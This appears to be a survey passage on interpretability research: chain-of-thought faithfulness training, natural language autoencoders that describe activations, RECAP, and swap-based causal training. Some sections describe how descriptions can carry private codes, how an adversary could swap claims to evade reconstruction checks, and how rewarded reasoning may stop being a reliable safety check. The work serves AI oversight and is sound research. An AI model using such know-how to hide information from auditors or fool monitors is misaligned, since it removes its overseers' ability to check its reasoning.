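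In *chain-of-thought* reasoning, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) added cues to questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. A second model read the reasoning and predicted what the first would have answered without the cue. Training rewarded reasoning that led to a correct prediction. When the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to state the cue's influence.

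In models with up to 235 billion weights, this improved detection of influential cues by about 35 points, on a scale that penalises both missed cues and false alarms. Predictions improved by only 2 points for more general changes to the questions. The improvement also didn't extend to cues that count against an answer.

Hase and Potts wanted to change only the model's stated reasoning. The model could go on deferring to the professor as long as its reasoning admitted it. They mixed the model's own answers to the cue-free questions into the training data to keep its behaviour stable. But reasoning that comes before an answer can influence it, so the reasoning and the behaviour are hard to separate here. A separate question is whether reasoning remains a reliable safety check once training has rewarded it.

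### Training in both directions

Most of these explanations concern a single decision. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) distinguishes explanations of the difference between two inputs from descriptions of a general property, such as "I am helpful". Pres and colleagues trained models to give general descriptions, and of the researchers covered here, only they compared both directions of training.

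The first experiment used a case in which the truth is measurable. A model learned to imitate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads. For half of the coins, it saw only the flips, not the probabilities. It was then rewarded for stating probabilities that made its own flips likely. On 40 of those coins, the fit between its stated probabilities and its flips rose from an R² of −0.23 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect and a negative value is worse than always guessing the average. On ten coins left out of this training, the fit reached 0.64, about the same as for a model that had learned the true probabilities of the other 90 (0.62).

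Pres and colleagues then studied rules about risky requests. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct described what it would and wouldn't do for a type of request, and a panel of model judges scored whether its responses followed that description. To test the rules, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, predict which of 400 borderline requests the trained model would refuse. They also measured how often harmful requests succeeded and how often the model refused harmless ones.

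| What training changed | NSG of the stated rules | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | −0.09 | 15% | 1 to 3% |
| Explanations | 0.81 | somewhat below 15% | 3% |
| Both | 0.66 | 3.5% | 7% |
| Behaviour | −0.29 | 0.5% | 10% |

Training the model to explain itself made its explanations far more informative. When Gemini wrote requests that the model should refuse under its own stated rule, the model refused 92% of them after training, up from 36% before. Its behaviour also became slightly safer, even though the training penalized changes in behaviour.

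Training the behaviour made the model much safer but its explanations more misleading to an outside observer. Pres and colleagues think the original rules were too vague, so the judges who scored the training and the model that tested it interpreted them differently. The stated rules may not have been necessary, because a model trained only on judgements of its responses, without reference to any rule, was slightly better at refusing the requests that Gemini expected it to refuse.

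Li and colleagues had suggested this reverse direction, in which the model is trained to follow the principle it states, because a stated principle can be good even when it doesn't accurately describe the model. If the training succeeds, it makes the explanation true without revealing anything about how the model worked before.

Training in either direction can also produce trivial agreement between explanations and behavior. A model that says it will refuse every request and then does so is perfectly consistent, so Pres and colleagues added a penalty for unnecessary refusals. In early attempts, the model often gave the principle "be safe" for every situation, which fits almost any response and predicts very little. Training rewarded precise rules only when the model would refuse some of the training requests and accept others. Qwen3-8B accepted so many requests that a vague rule could score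 as well as a precise one.

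## Can written descriptions of activations be made checkable by training the network?

Developers can make parts of a written description checkable by deciding in advance which facts matter and training the network to keep those facts easy to read from its activations. An auditor can then compare a claim in the description with what a newly trained probe reads from the same activation. Dingeto (2026) trained small language models this way in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*. Without such training, a description can be fluent and useful even though most of its details are false.

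### A sentence as the bottleneck

A concept bottleneck needs a list of concepts. *Explanation Bottleneck Models* (Yamaguchi and Nishida, 2024) replaces the list with a short text that the network writes about an image, and a classifier predicts the answer from that text. For a photograph of a California gull, training gradually shifted the text towards details that help identify the species, such as the yellow beak.

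The network starts from BLIP, a model that can already write captions. The training images come without human-written explanations, so the task only tells the network whether its answer was right. With that signal alone the text falls apart, because the classifier can learn to use any string of words that tends to accompany a species. Yamaguchi and Nishida therefore keep a frozen copy of the original captioner. For each image *x*, the copy writes a reference caption $e_{\text{ref}}$, and a second loss term penalises the network if it gives that caption a low probability:

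$$L = L_{\text{task}} - \lambda \log p(e_{\text{ref}} \mid x)$$

They call this term *explanation distillation*. The table shows what happens without it. The match score uses CLIP to measure how well the text fits the image. Perplexity uses GPT-2, an older language model, to measure how unnatural the text is, so lower is better.

| Network | Birds: accuracy | Birds: match | Birds: perplexity | ImageNet: accuracy | ImageNet: match | ImageNet: perplexity |
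|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With distillation | 81.0% | 0.79 | 167 | 67.8% | 0.79 | 123 |
| Without it | 61.9% | 0.51 | 431 | 66.6% | 0.50 | 517 |

On ImageNet, the network without distillation lost only about one percentage point of accuracy even though its text had become gibberish, so high accuracy is not evidence that the text explains anything.

One reason is that the classifier in the standard version also receives the image features directly, so it can bypass the text. When Yamaguchi and Nishida gave the classifier only the text, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 67.8% to 18.3%. When they replaced the texts for birds with random words, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 44.4%, which they take as evidence that the text is a reliable explanation. The text clearly matters, but a network that can pick the right species out of 200 in 44% of cases when given random words must get a lot of its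 information from the image.

Larger captioning models largely remove the need for a bypass. With versions of LLaVA, classifiers given only the text reached 71 to 74% accuracy on ImageNet, within two points of those also given the image. Without a bypass, the text is a bottleneck. Distillation keeps the text close to what a captioner would write, but the loss doesn't measure whether the text is true or prevent it from simply naming the answer.

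### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

These texts describe an image, whereas an auditor may want to know what a network's activations contain. Li and colleagues trained models to describe activations using existing descriptions as targets, but most activations don't have one. In May 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, presented a method from Anthropic that doesn't need existing descriptions.

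A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two models, both made from copies of the language model under study. The *verbaliser* receives one activation and writes a description of it, up to about 500 tokens long. The *reconstructor* reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If *h* is the activation, *z* the description and $\hat h(z)$ the rebuilt activation, the loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h(z)\|^2$$

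The reconstructor learns by ordinary training, while the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning and receives a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. The model under study stays fixed throughout.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as the share of the variation in activations that the reconstructor recovers. Guessing the average activation every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The score doesn't measure whether the descriptions are true. Their autoencoders for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8, leaving 20 to 40% of the variation unexplained.

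The loss doesn't require the description to be readable or to have anything to do with the activation's meaning. In some early runs, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. The researchers now start by training both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each passage. During reinforcement learning, a KL penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to that starting style. Like explanation distillation, these measures keep the text readable but don't check whether it is accurate.

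The descriptions can still be informative. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "had to grab it", the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse, a house and cheese instead of the rabbit, habit and carrots. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

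In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

A verbaliser may just restate the passage the model is reading, which *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls "text inversion". The paper tests verbalisers on models that hint at a secret word but never say it, so a description that names the word can't have copied it from the passage. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used similar models and found that descriptions did name the word, most often at the start of the model's reply.

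In another experiment, Qwen3-8B had to identify the native language of people who had written English essays. It did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essays, so the descriptions contained information that the model had but didn't report when asked. This advantage may be limited to weaker models, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the essays alone.

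### Why the words needn't be true

Suppose an activation records which of twelve places a story mentions, and the verbaliser has twelve place words. It could write "market" for every forest and "forest" for every harbour, as long as the reconstructor learns the same pairing. There are 12! = 479,001,600 ways to pair the words with the places. All of them allow perfect reconstruction, but only one makes every word true. Training on summaries beforehand makes the true pairing a likely starting point, but the reconstruction loss can be equally low for any pairing.

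Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make a related argument about claims about what an activation does. Suppose we describe an activation as responding to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", then add that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough to identify the activation, the second adds nothing to the reconstruction. We could replace the second part with a false account of the activation's purpose, and the score would change only to the extent that the new wording happened to alter the rebuilt activation.

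The rabbit experiment is a partial answer, because editing the word changed what the model wrote. Šekrst and Geld accept that such an edit shows the word picks out a state that influences the output, but they note that this evidence comes from intervening on the model, not from the reconstruction score. They want reports to list claims based on each kind of evidence separately, and to mark a claim about an activation's purpose as a hypothesis until it has passed an intervention test.

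In practice, training puts some pressure on descriptions to be true. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, losing a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than losing a false one. The difference was noisy, though, and the share of false claims stayed about the same during training. False claims usually fit the theme of the passage. For example, a description for a passage about Korean historical records cited a real historical source that the passage didn't mention.

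In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) reran the method on open models and had a language model compare each claim with the passage that produced the activation. They found a worse trend, with the passage supporting fewer of the claims as reconstruction improved. In four autoencoders that Anthropic had released, between 76 and 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted. For example, one passage gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the passage was about someone's real name, but it offered "Kristopher Ellis" and two other inventions.

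These percentages only approximate how often a description is wrong about the activation. A true statement about what the model plans to write next could count as unsupported, because the passage doesn't contain it. Still, a language model that read only a description could pick the passage's true continuation out of ten candidates 97 to 99% of the time. A description can apparently convey the subject of a passage very well while inventing most of the details.

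### Flipping one claim at a time

Dingeto tested which claims the reconstruction depends on. The test changes a single claim in a description and measures how much worse the reconstruction becomes. The score *r* is based on the cosine, a measure of how closely two activations point in the same direction:

$$r = \frac{\cos(\hat h, h) - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}, \qquad \Delta r(c) = r(z) - r(z \text{ with claim } c \text{ flipped})$$

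The floor is the average cosine for mismatched activations, so *r* is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect match. A claim counts as *grounded* if flipping it lowers the score by more than a chosen threshold, such as 0.05, but a grounded claim can still be false.

Dingeto trained small language models on stories made from a template, so that the truth would be known exactly. Each story names a character, a place and an object, and later an activity and something the character finds. The verbaliser reads an activation from the middle of the story, before the last two details appear.

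In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later juggles and finds a bead. The verbaliser wrote that she was at the market with a mirror, and later painted and found a shell. The reconstruction scored 0.94, nearly perfect. When Dingeto changed "mirror" to another object, the score dropped by 0.11, to 0.83. The table gives the result for each claim.

| Claim | Truth | Drop in score when flipped | Result |
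|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 | true, not grounded |
| market | forest | 0.10 | false, grounded |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 | false, grounded |
| paint | juggle | 0.14 | false, grounded |
| shell | bead | 0.00 | false, not grounded |

The only true claim hardly mattered, but three false ones did. The most revealing of these is "paint", because the model produced this activation before it reached the activity. The word therefore can't be a poor description of the activity, and the verbaliser and reconstructor must have been using it to pass on something else.

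This is a *private code*, in which two models trained together use wording to pass information even though its ordinary meaning is false. Such codes appeared in all five runs of standard training. In the affected parts of the descriptions, the share of claims that were grounded was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that were true.

Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen this verbaliser's descriptions. The share of grounded claims in the affected parts fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims remained grounded, so the new reconstructor was not simply worse. Like the new reconstructor, a person reading the description has not learned the code.

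### The released autoencoder has a different problem

Dingeto also flipped 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from a released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B. The reconstructions scored 0.84 on average, but only 2.1% of the claims were grounded at the threshold of 0.05 (4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10).

These percentages are lower bounds. In a control where the activation was known to contain a topic, the method recovered that topic only 28% of the time. If it missed specific claims at the same rate, the corrected figure would be about 7.5%, which is still small. A description may also repeat the same information in different words, so flipping one claim would leave the rest intact.

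The result depends heavily on careful editing. When Dingeto used one language model to flip the claims, only 68% of its edits were valid. It often rewrote the surrounding text too, which made claims look about seven times as grounded as they were. The reported figures are based on edits by another model, 99% of which were valid.

This autoencoder showed little sign of a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions kept 89% of the original score, while hiding their content words left only 4%, so the reconstructor seems to use the general meaning. Probes also recovered specific facts from the activations about three times less accurately than the general topic, so many of the details were probably never in the activation. A better verbaliser could omit such details but couldn't report them correctly.

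Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, reached a similar result in a different way, using the autoencoder's own reconstructor to test which of two descriptions better fitted an activation. The correct description fitted better than one from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative differed in just one claim, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", the correct description fitted better only 60.2% of the time, averaged over conversations, which is barely distinguishable from guessing given the standard error of 6.7 points.

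The second result is weaker than it sounds, because Denamganaï had to assume that the verbaliser's original description was true. If most of its claims are unsupported, many comparisons were between two false claims, and a good judge would have no reason to prefer either. In the check for private codes, which doesn't depend on that assumption, replacing a description with another model's paraphrase did only 2.1% as much damage as replacing it with a description of a different conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that paraphrasing the Claude descriptions or translating them into French did little harm. Private codes are a demonstrated risk of the training method, but the larger autoencoders tested so far don't appear to rely on them.

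### Improving the verbaliser

The simplest response is to reward the verbaliser for something better than reconstruction, as Dingeto did by rewarding grounded clauses. The reward rose because the verbaliser learned to merge and rearrange its sentences in ways that raised the measured share of grounded clauses, but the separate test of individual claims showed no improvement.

Bazzani and Mossing instead used a language model to reward true claims about the passage and penalise false ones. Applying this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague and heavily hedged, which made them less likely to be wrong. Using it only for the last 50 training steps, after 500 ordinary ones, made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. The main drawback was that the verbaliser became less likely to detect concepts that the researchers had added to the activations.

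Longer training can also make descriptions less helpful to auditors. Results on all of Bazzani and Mossing's tests improved during the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions revealed less about the methods the model used for mathematics problems, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details that help the reconstructor may displace details that would help a person.

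Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task. The usual loss compares the activation with a single best guess, so some useful information does not lower it. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, with length 1. The four directions average to zero, so any guess of length 1 has an expected squared error of 2. If the verbaliser correctly says "horizontal", that rules out up and down, but left and right also average to zero, so the expected error is still 2.

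Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and rewards descriptions that help remove the noise. For example, if the activation points right and the noisy copy lies halfway between right and up, the word "horizontal" is enough to identify the original direction. On three open models, this reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78–84% to 61–73%, while the descriptions remained about as useful for predictions. The method slows the growth of false details, but most claims are still unsupported or contradicted. The researchers note that it rewards predicting the activation and doesn't check claims against the passage.

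A judge that reads the passage can check a claim about the passage, but not a claim that the model is planning to deceive someone, because the passage isn't enough to determine whether that is true.

### Why pulling activations towards the description fails

All of these methods leave the network under study unchanged. Another option is to train the network until its activations match their descriptions. The obvious way is to add a loss for the distance between each activation and its reconstruction. Dingeto tried this and found that it destroyed information.

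For example, suppose an activation is (3, 2), where the first number encodes the character and the second encodes the object. The description mentions only the character, so the reconstruction is (3, 0) and the squared distance is 4. Either a better description or a smaller second number would reduce this distance. If training shrinks the second number from 2 to 0.5, the squared distance falls to 0.25. If training shrinks it to zero, the description matches the activation perfectly, but the network no longer encodes the object.

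This *representation collapse* happened at every strength of the loss that Dingeto tried. Freshly trained probes also failed to find the lost content, so the network hadn't just moved it somewhere else. Its next-word predictions were no worse, which suggests that they hadn't depended on that content. The training would look successful if judged by the conformity that the loss rewards.

Using a fixed probe as the standard causes a different problem, called *probe drift*. As the network trains, it changes how it represents the same information, and a probe fitted earlier stops working. Fel and colleagues had to recalculate their background direction every 50 steps for a similar reason. In Dingeto's experiments, probe performance fell almost to chance within 1,500 training steps. The activations still contained the information, and a simple conversion from new activations to old ones restored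 the probes in all nine cases tested. Fitting the conversion required about 7,000 pairs of activations but no labels. No conversion can restore a probe after a collapse, because the activations no longer contain the information.

### RECAP: keeping chosen content readable

Dingeto therefore trains the network on labels from outside it. The method is called RECAP, short for "Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors". The predictors, or *heads*, are weighted sums that read an activation *h* and predict labels *y*, such as the place and object in a story. Their loss, with weight *w*, is added to the usual loss for predicting the next token:

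$$L = L_{\text{language}} + w\,L_{\text{heads}}(h, y)$$

The network can't reduce the second term by discarding information about the place, because the label is still "forest". The heads are trained with the network, so they adapt as its representations change. They take the activation directly as input, without a description in between, so the verbaliser and reconstructor play no part in this training and can't influence it through a private code.

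A head and a network that train together could still develop an encoding that only that head can decode. Dingeto therefore ignores the heads when testing, fits a new probe to the trained network, and counts the chosen content as readable only if the new probe can find it.

In the template stories, fresh probes read the chosen details with 100% accuracy in all five runs. The language loss rose by only 0.001 nats, which means the typical probability the network gives to the right next token fell by about 0.1%. Dingeto then trained new autoencoders on these networks in the usual way. The autoencoders' claims about the chosen details were almost always true and grounded with either reconstructor, and no private codes appeared.

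For the story about Mia, the new description correctly mentioned the forest and the compass, and flipping either word lowered the score by more than 0.3. It also said that she juggled, which happened to be right, and that she found an acorn, which was wrong. Flipping these two claims had no effect, as expected for claims about text the model hadn't yet processed.

For an ordinary network, the verbaliser made 1,200 claims about details that the activations could have contained, and 733 were false. An auditor with fresh probes could confidently contradict only 27 of the false claims. After RECAP, all 1,200 claims were true, and the probes could confirm every one.

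### The results on Pythia-160M

Template stories are much simpler than ordinary text, so Dingeto also continued training Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights. The labels came directly from the text. The heads had to predict which of a fixed set of common words had appeared in the last 64 tokens, and which token had appeared eight positions earlier. The table shows how well fresh probes detected whether a chosen word had appeared. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

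| Training | Increase in language loss (nats) | Fresh probe |
|---|---|---|
| Without RECAP | – | 0.77–0.80 |
| 8 words, simple loss | 0.047 | 1.00 |
| 64 words, simple loss | 0.064 | 0.95–0.97 |
| 64 words, balanced loss | 0.010 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512 words, balanced loss | 0.14–0.20 | 0.97–0.99 |

With the balanced loss, the increase in next-token prediction loss for 64 words is too small to distinguish from zero. For 512 words, the increase is a substantial 0.14 to 0.20 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by 13 to 18%. The activations have only 768 numbers, so more chosen words leave less room for other information. The balanced runs also used different values of *w*, 0.1 for 64 words and 1 for 512, so the comparison is less exact.

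The *balanced* loss gives more weight to the rare cases in which a word is present. With 512 words and the simple loss, training looked successful because the heads reached a low loss, but fresh probes found no extra information. If a word appears in only 1.5% of passages, a head that always predicts "absent" is right 98.5% of the time.

At this scale, RECAP improved the written descriptions less than the probes, and the descriptions remained unreliable. After RECAP, 44% of the words that a new verbaliser reported had appeared in the text, compared with 6% for the ordinary network. Many of the false reports were grounded. When a fresh probe was set to find the same share of the words, it was right about 80% of the time. Neither a larger reconstructor nor a direct reward for truth closed this gap.

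The probe can at least check the description. Given one true and one false claim, it scored the true one higher 96.5% of the time on the network trained with RECAP, and 82.3% of the time on the network trained without it. Dingeto then simulated an adversary who replaces a true word with whichever false one keeps the reconstruction score highest. These substitutions lowered the score by only 0.022, compared with 0.173 for random false words, so the score would rarely have exposed them. The probe still ranked the true claims above the adversary's false ones 95% of the time on the network trained with RECAP, but only 51% of the time on the one trained without it.

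### What RECAP leaves unchecked

The protection applies only to the chosen content. For the next 64 most common words, which had no heads, the probe did no better on the RECAP network than on the ordinary one. RECAP therefore makes the network conform to a list of labels rather than to whatever a verbaliser might write about it. Labels for words in a passage are easy to get, but nobody has comparable labels for whether a model is planning to mislead its user, which is the kind of claim an auditor would most like to check.

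RECAP training also has to continue during any later training. When Dingeto removed the heads and trained the Pythia network further, the probe's score fell from about 0.99 to 0.84 within 250 steps and to 0.80 after 2,000, close to the level without RECAP. Applying the extra loss at every tenth step kept the score between 0.85 and 0.90. A developer who uses RECAP early and then fine-tunes the model without it would lose most of the benefit. Adding RECAP to a finished network requires training it again. Most of the Pythia results come from single runs, and nobody has reported a test on a large model.

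The network may also make little use of the content it keeps readable, because the heads sit on a side branch. When Dingeto replaced activations at the point where the heads read them, behaviour changed by only about 0.003.

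## Does a matching explanation show how the network computes its answer?

A match shows that the network has a variable that tracks the named concept, but not how much the answer depends on that variable or what else the network computes. RECAP's chosen content, for example, was easy to read but had hardly any effect on the network's behaviour. We can learn more by changing a variable and watching the output, and some researchers train networks to respond correctly to such changes.

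### Two networks with the same label

Suppose two networks grade knee x-rays. Each has a variable *c*, labelled "bone spurs", which is 1 when spurs are present and 0 when they are absent. Each also has an unlabelled variable *r*, which equals *c* in 95% of x-rays. The networks compute their scores differently:

$$s_A = 4c, \qquad s_B = 0.5c + 3.5r$$

In both networks, *c* always matches the radiologists' labels, so the networks have the same conformity. They also give the same score whenever *r* equals *c*. But if someone switches *c* from 1 to 0 and leaves *r* at 1, network A's score falls by 4 and network B's by only 0.5. A radiologist who removes a wrongly reported bone spur would therefore change A's grade but hardly affect B's.

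This is the core of the argument that conformity is weak evidence. An observation favours A over B only if it is more likely under A:

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{match})}{P(B \mid \text{match})} = \frac{P(\text{match} \mid A)}{P(\text{match} \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

Training pushes *c* towards its label in both networks. If a match has a probability of 0.99 in each, the ratio of these probabilities (the middle fraction) is 1, so observing the match doesn't change the odds. The label is true by construction, but many networks satisfy it, and it doesn't show which of them training produced.

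*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that a human-readable interpretation doesn't identify the circuit it describes (the part of a network that carries out a task).

Accuracy on ordinary data is limited evidence of whether a network uses *c* or *r*. The two differ in about 50 of 1,000 x-rays. If the right grade follows the bone spurs in those cases, B will make mistakes, but if it follows whatever *r* measures, B will look like the better network.

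### Why a working variable may be enough

The opposing view is that someone who can predict and control network A through its variable *c* understands *c* in the sense that matters for using the network. The variable is part of the computation, and we can correctly predict what switching it off will do. Similarly, a driver knows that turning the wheel left turns the car left, and this knowledge is no less true because engineers built the car that way.

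Madsen and colleagues add that explanations found after training are not necessarily stronger evidence. They cite work in which sparse autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points found different sets of features.

The argument can even apply to network B. If B's explanation reports 0.5 from bone spurs and 3.5 from an unlabelled variable, it correctly predicts the effect of switching *c* off. The explanation is then causally faithful, but its coverage is weak because it names the source of only 12.5% of a score of 4. So the argument is sound for explanations that report the size of each contribution, if someone has tested those sizes, but it doesn't support a label that merely matches.

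### Training a network to respond correctly to swaps

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses a training loss that depends on how the network responds to changes. The method, *interchange intervention training*, starts with a *causal model*, a small program with the steps the network should follow to reach its answer. The researchers also choose which neurons should hold each of the program's variables.

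Each training step uses two inputs, a *base* and a *source*. The researchers run the program on the base but give one variable *V* the value it has for the source, and they record the answer. They do the same in the network, copying the activations of the neurons $N_V$ assigned to that variable. The loss penalises any difference between the two outputs:

$$L_{\text{swap}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(\text{program}(b;\, V \leftarrow V(s)),\; \text{network}(b;\, N_V \leftarrow N_V(s))\big)$$

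If this loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the program correctly predicts what every such swap does to the network. But the loss can be above zero even when the network gives the right answer after every swap.

Their smallest example is a network that should output "true" only when both of its inputs are true. The program stores each input in its own variable and then combines them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the network computes

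$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2, \qquad s = h_1 + h_2 - 1$$

and outputs "true" if *s* is above zero. It answers all four possible inputs correctly. For two true inputs, for example, *s* is 0.5 + 0.55 − 1 = 0.05.

Now suppose the base is (1, 0), the source is (0, 1), and we copy the second neuron's activation from the source. The program then holds two true values, so it outputs "true". The network has $h_1$ = 0.45 and $h_2$ = 0.5, which gives *s* = −0.05 and the answer "false". The first neuron normally receives an extra 0.05 from the second input, which is a small case of leakage, and *s* can't get above zero without it.

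The network agreed with the program on 26 of the 32 possible swaps, or 81.25%. A single training step on the failed pair brought this to 100% without changing any ordinary answer. The step raised the other weights enough that the leak no longer altered any answer, but it left the two weights of 0.05 unchanged, so each neuron still carries a little information about the wrong input.

### Digits, sentences and unfamiliar inputs

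In a larger experiment, each picture contained four handwritten digits in a grid. The top-left digit determined which of the other three was the right answer. In the test pictures, certain digits were in positions where they had never appeared during training.

The table gives results in per cent. "Label matching" means training the network to make it easier for small classifiers to read each digit from the neurons assigned to it. "Recombined pictures" are extra training pictures made by copying a digit from one picture into another.

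| Training | Right answers, training pictures | Right answers, test pictures | Right responses to swaps, test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1 | 0.0 | 20.6 |
| Label matching | 99.6 | 0.0 | 20.5 |
| Swaps | 99.6 | 93.9 | 94.9 |
| Swaps and label matching | 99.6 | 96.0 | 96.6 |
| Recombined pictures | 99.4 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Swaps within the same position only | 99.4 | 0.1 | 16.9 |

Label matching did nothing for the test pictures, but the last row makes this weaker support for the argument against conformity than it looks. The successful version also copied activations between positions, for example from top left to bottom right, which taught the network that all four positions hold the same kind of thing. Without those swaps between positions, the network still responded correctly to 99.5% of swaps on training pictures but failed on the test pictures. Label matching used a separate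 classifier for each position and never taught the network that the positions were alike, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to it. Recombined pictures did almost as well as swaps and didn't require changing activations inside the network.

Another experiment shows more clearly that a network can give right answers without performing the prescribed computation. BERT, an older language model, had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The program first compared the two verb phrases and then used the result. After training on extra sentences made by exchanging phrases, BERT answered almost perfectly but had very low accuracy on swaps, which showed that it wasn't following the program's steps. Swap training brought accuracy on both the task and the swaps to nearly 100%, as long as the researchers placed the variable in the sixth layer or later.

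### What a perfect swap score leaves open

The method needs someone who already knows how the task should be solved. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) points out that the researcher has to supply the causal model or the alignment between its variables and the network. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which uses the method for people with diabetes, notes that mapping the variables to different neurons can yield different results. Geiger and colleagues found that placing the digit variables close to the output didn't work.

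Training never swaps the neurons that have no assigned variable, which is a more serious gap. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that should compute 3*x* + 2. The network gives the right outputs and its assigned part passes every swap, but other parts still influence the result.

To see how this can happen, suppose a third x-ray network, C, computes

$$s_C = 4c + 2r - 2q$$

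where *r* and *q* are unlabelled and equal on every training x-ray. They cancel, so every swap of *c* gives exactly what "4*c*" predicts. On an unusual x-ray with *r* = 1 and *q* = 0, the score is off by 2.

Gupta and colleagues close much of this gap with a *strictness loss*. It replaces the activation of an unassigned part with the value it takes on another input, and penalises the network if the output is no longer correct. In network C, changing *r* alone would move the score by 2, so training would shrink that weight. Without the strictness loss, some unassigned parts had much larger effects than they should have, and adding the loss made those effects far smaller. The loss protects only on inputs like those in training, and an unassigned part can still add a constant amount to the output.

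They used this stricter training to build 86 small networks, similar in design to language models, for testing tools that try to discover circuits. Because the training sets each network's circuit, researchers can check the tools' answers against it. They couldn't do this with an ordinary network, because nobody knows its circuit.

Even a perfect score on swaps doesn't single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tested only two candidate programs, but both fitted, and they found 159 ways to map them onto the neurons that passed every swap. When they searched for circuits first, they found 85 parts of the network that could each do the task alone. Each part had an average of 536 consistent readings as a sequence of logic gates.

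Larger networks had more explanations, though training one network on several tasks reduced the number. These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might be smaller in large models, but they say someone would have to demonstrate this. They also consider the reply that uniqueness doesn't matter if an explanation lets people predict and control the network. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations that posit different entities and make identical predictions. That reply works for a radiologist who wants to know what a correction will do, but less well for an investigator who wants to know which of two incompatible sequences of steps took place.

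Swaps can also overstate how well a network matches a program when researchers search for the variable after training. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently flexible translation between activations and variables makes any network match any program. In the paper's experiments, the program identified who receives something in a sentence, such as Juana when Kristi gives her a mango. With flexible translations, language models with random weights responded correctly to 100% of swaps, even though they could not do the task.

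This objection mostly doesn't apply to swap training, because the developers choose the neurons before training instead of searching for a translation afterwards. In this respect, a variable trained into chosen neurons is better evidence of how the network computes its answer than a variable found by searching a trained network.

### Information that a network stores but doesn't use

If network B's weights were 0 for *c* and 4 for *r*, a probe would still read bone spurs from *c* perfectly, but the network's answer wouldn't depend on *c*. This difference between storing and using information became an issue for written descriptions of neurons in 2023, after GPT-4 had described about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL.

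In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) sampled 300 of the neurons whose descriptions had the highest scores. They first tested whether each neuron was active on all the text that fitted its description, and on no other text. The neurons were active on 64% of the text that fitted their descriptions, and only 50% of the text that activated them fitted those descriptions.

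A description could score high despite such errors because each score came from ten pieces of text. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one text in 1,000 mentions 2001, five randomly chosen texts have only about a 0.5% chance of exposing the mistake.

Huang and colleagues then swapped activations to test whether the model uses what a neuron represents. Given the prompt "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. If a neuron represents the year and the model uses it, copying in its activation from the prompt "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They ran tests of this kind for numbers, verbs, times and places, and swapped whole groups of neurons at once. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen because their activity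 closely followed the relevant words had a far larger effect. No single neuron changed the behaviour on any task.

So the model did use this information, but the descriptions pointed to the wrong neurons, and single neurons were too small a unit. Huang and colleagues also blame the vague wording. More than 30% of the descriptions contained the phrase "related to", and it is unclear exactly which foods count as related to pizza. They would prefer a formal language, such as a programming language, which is what swap training uses.

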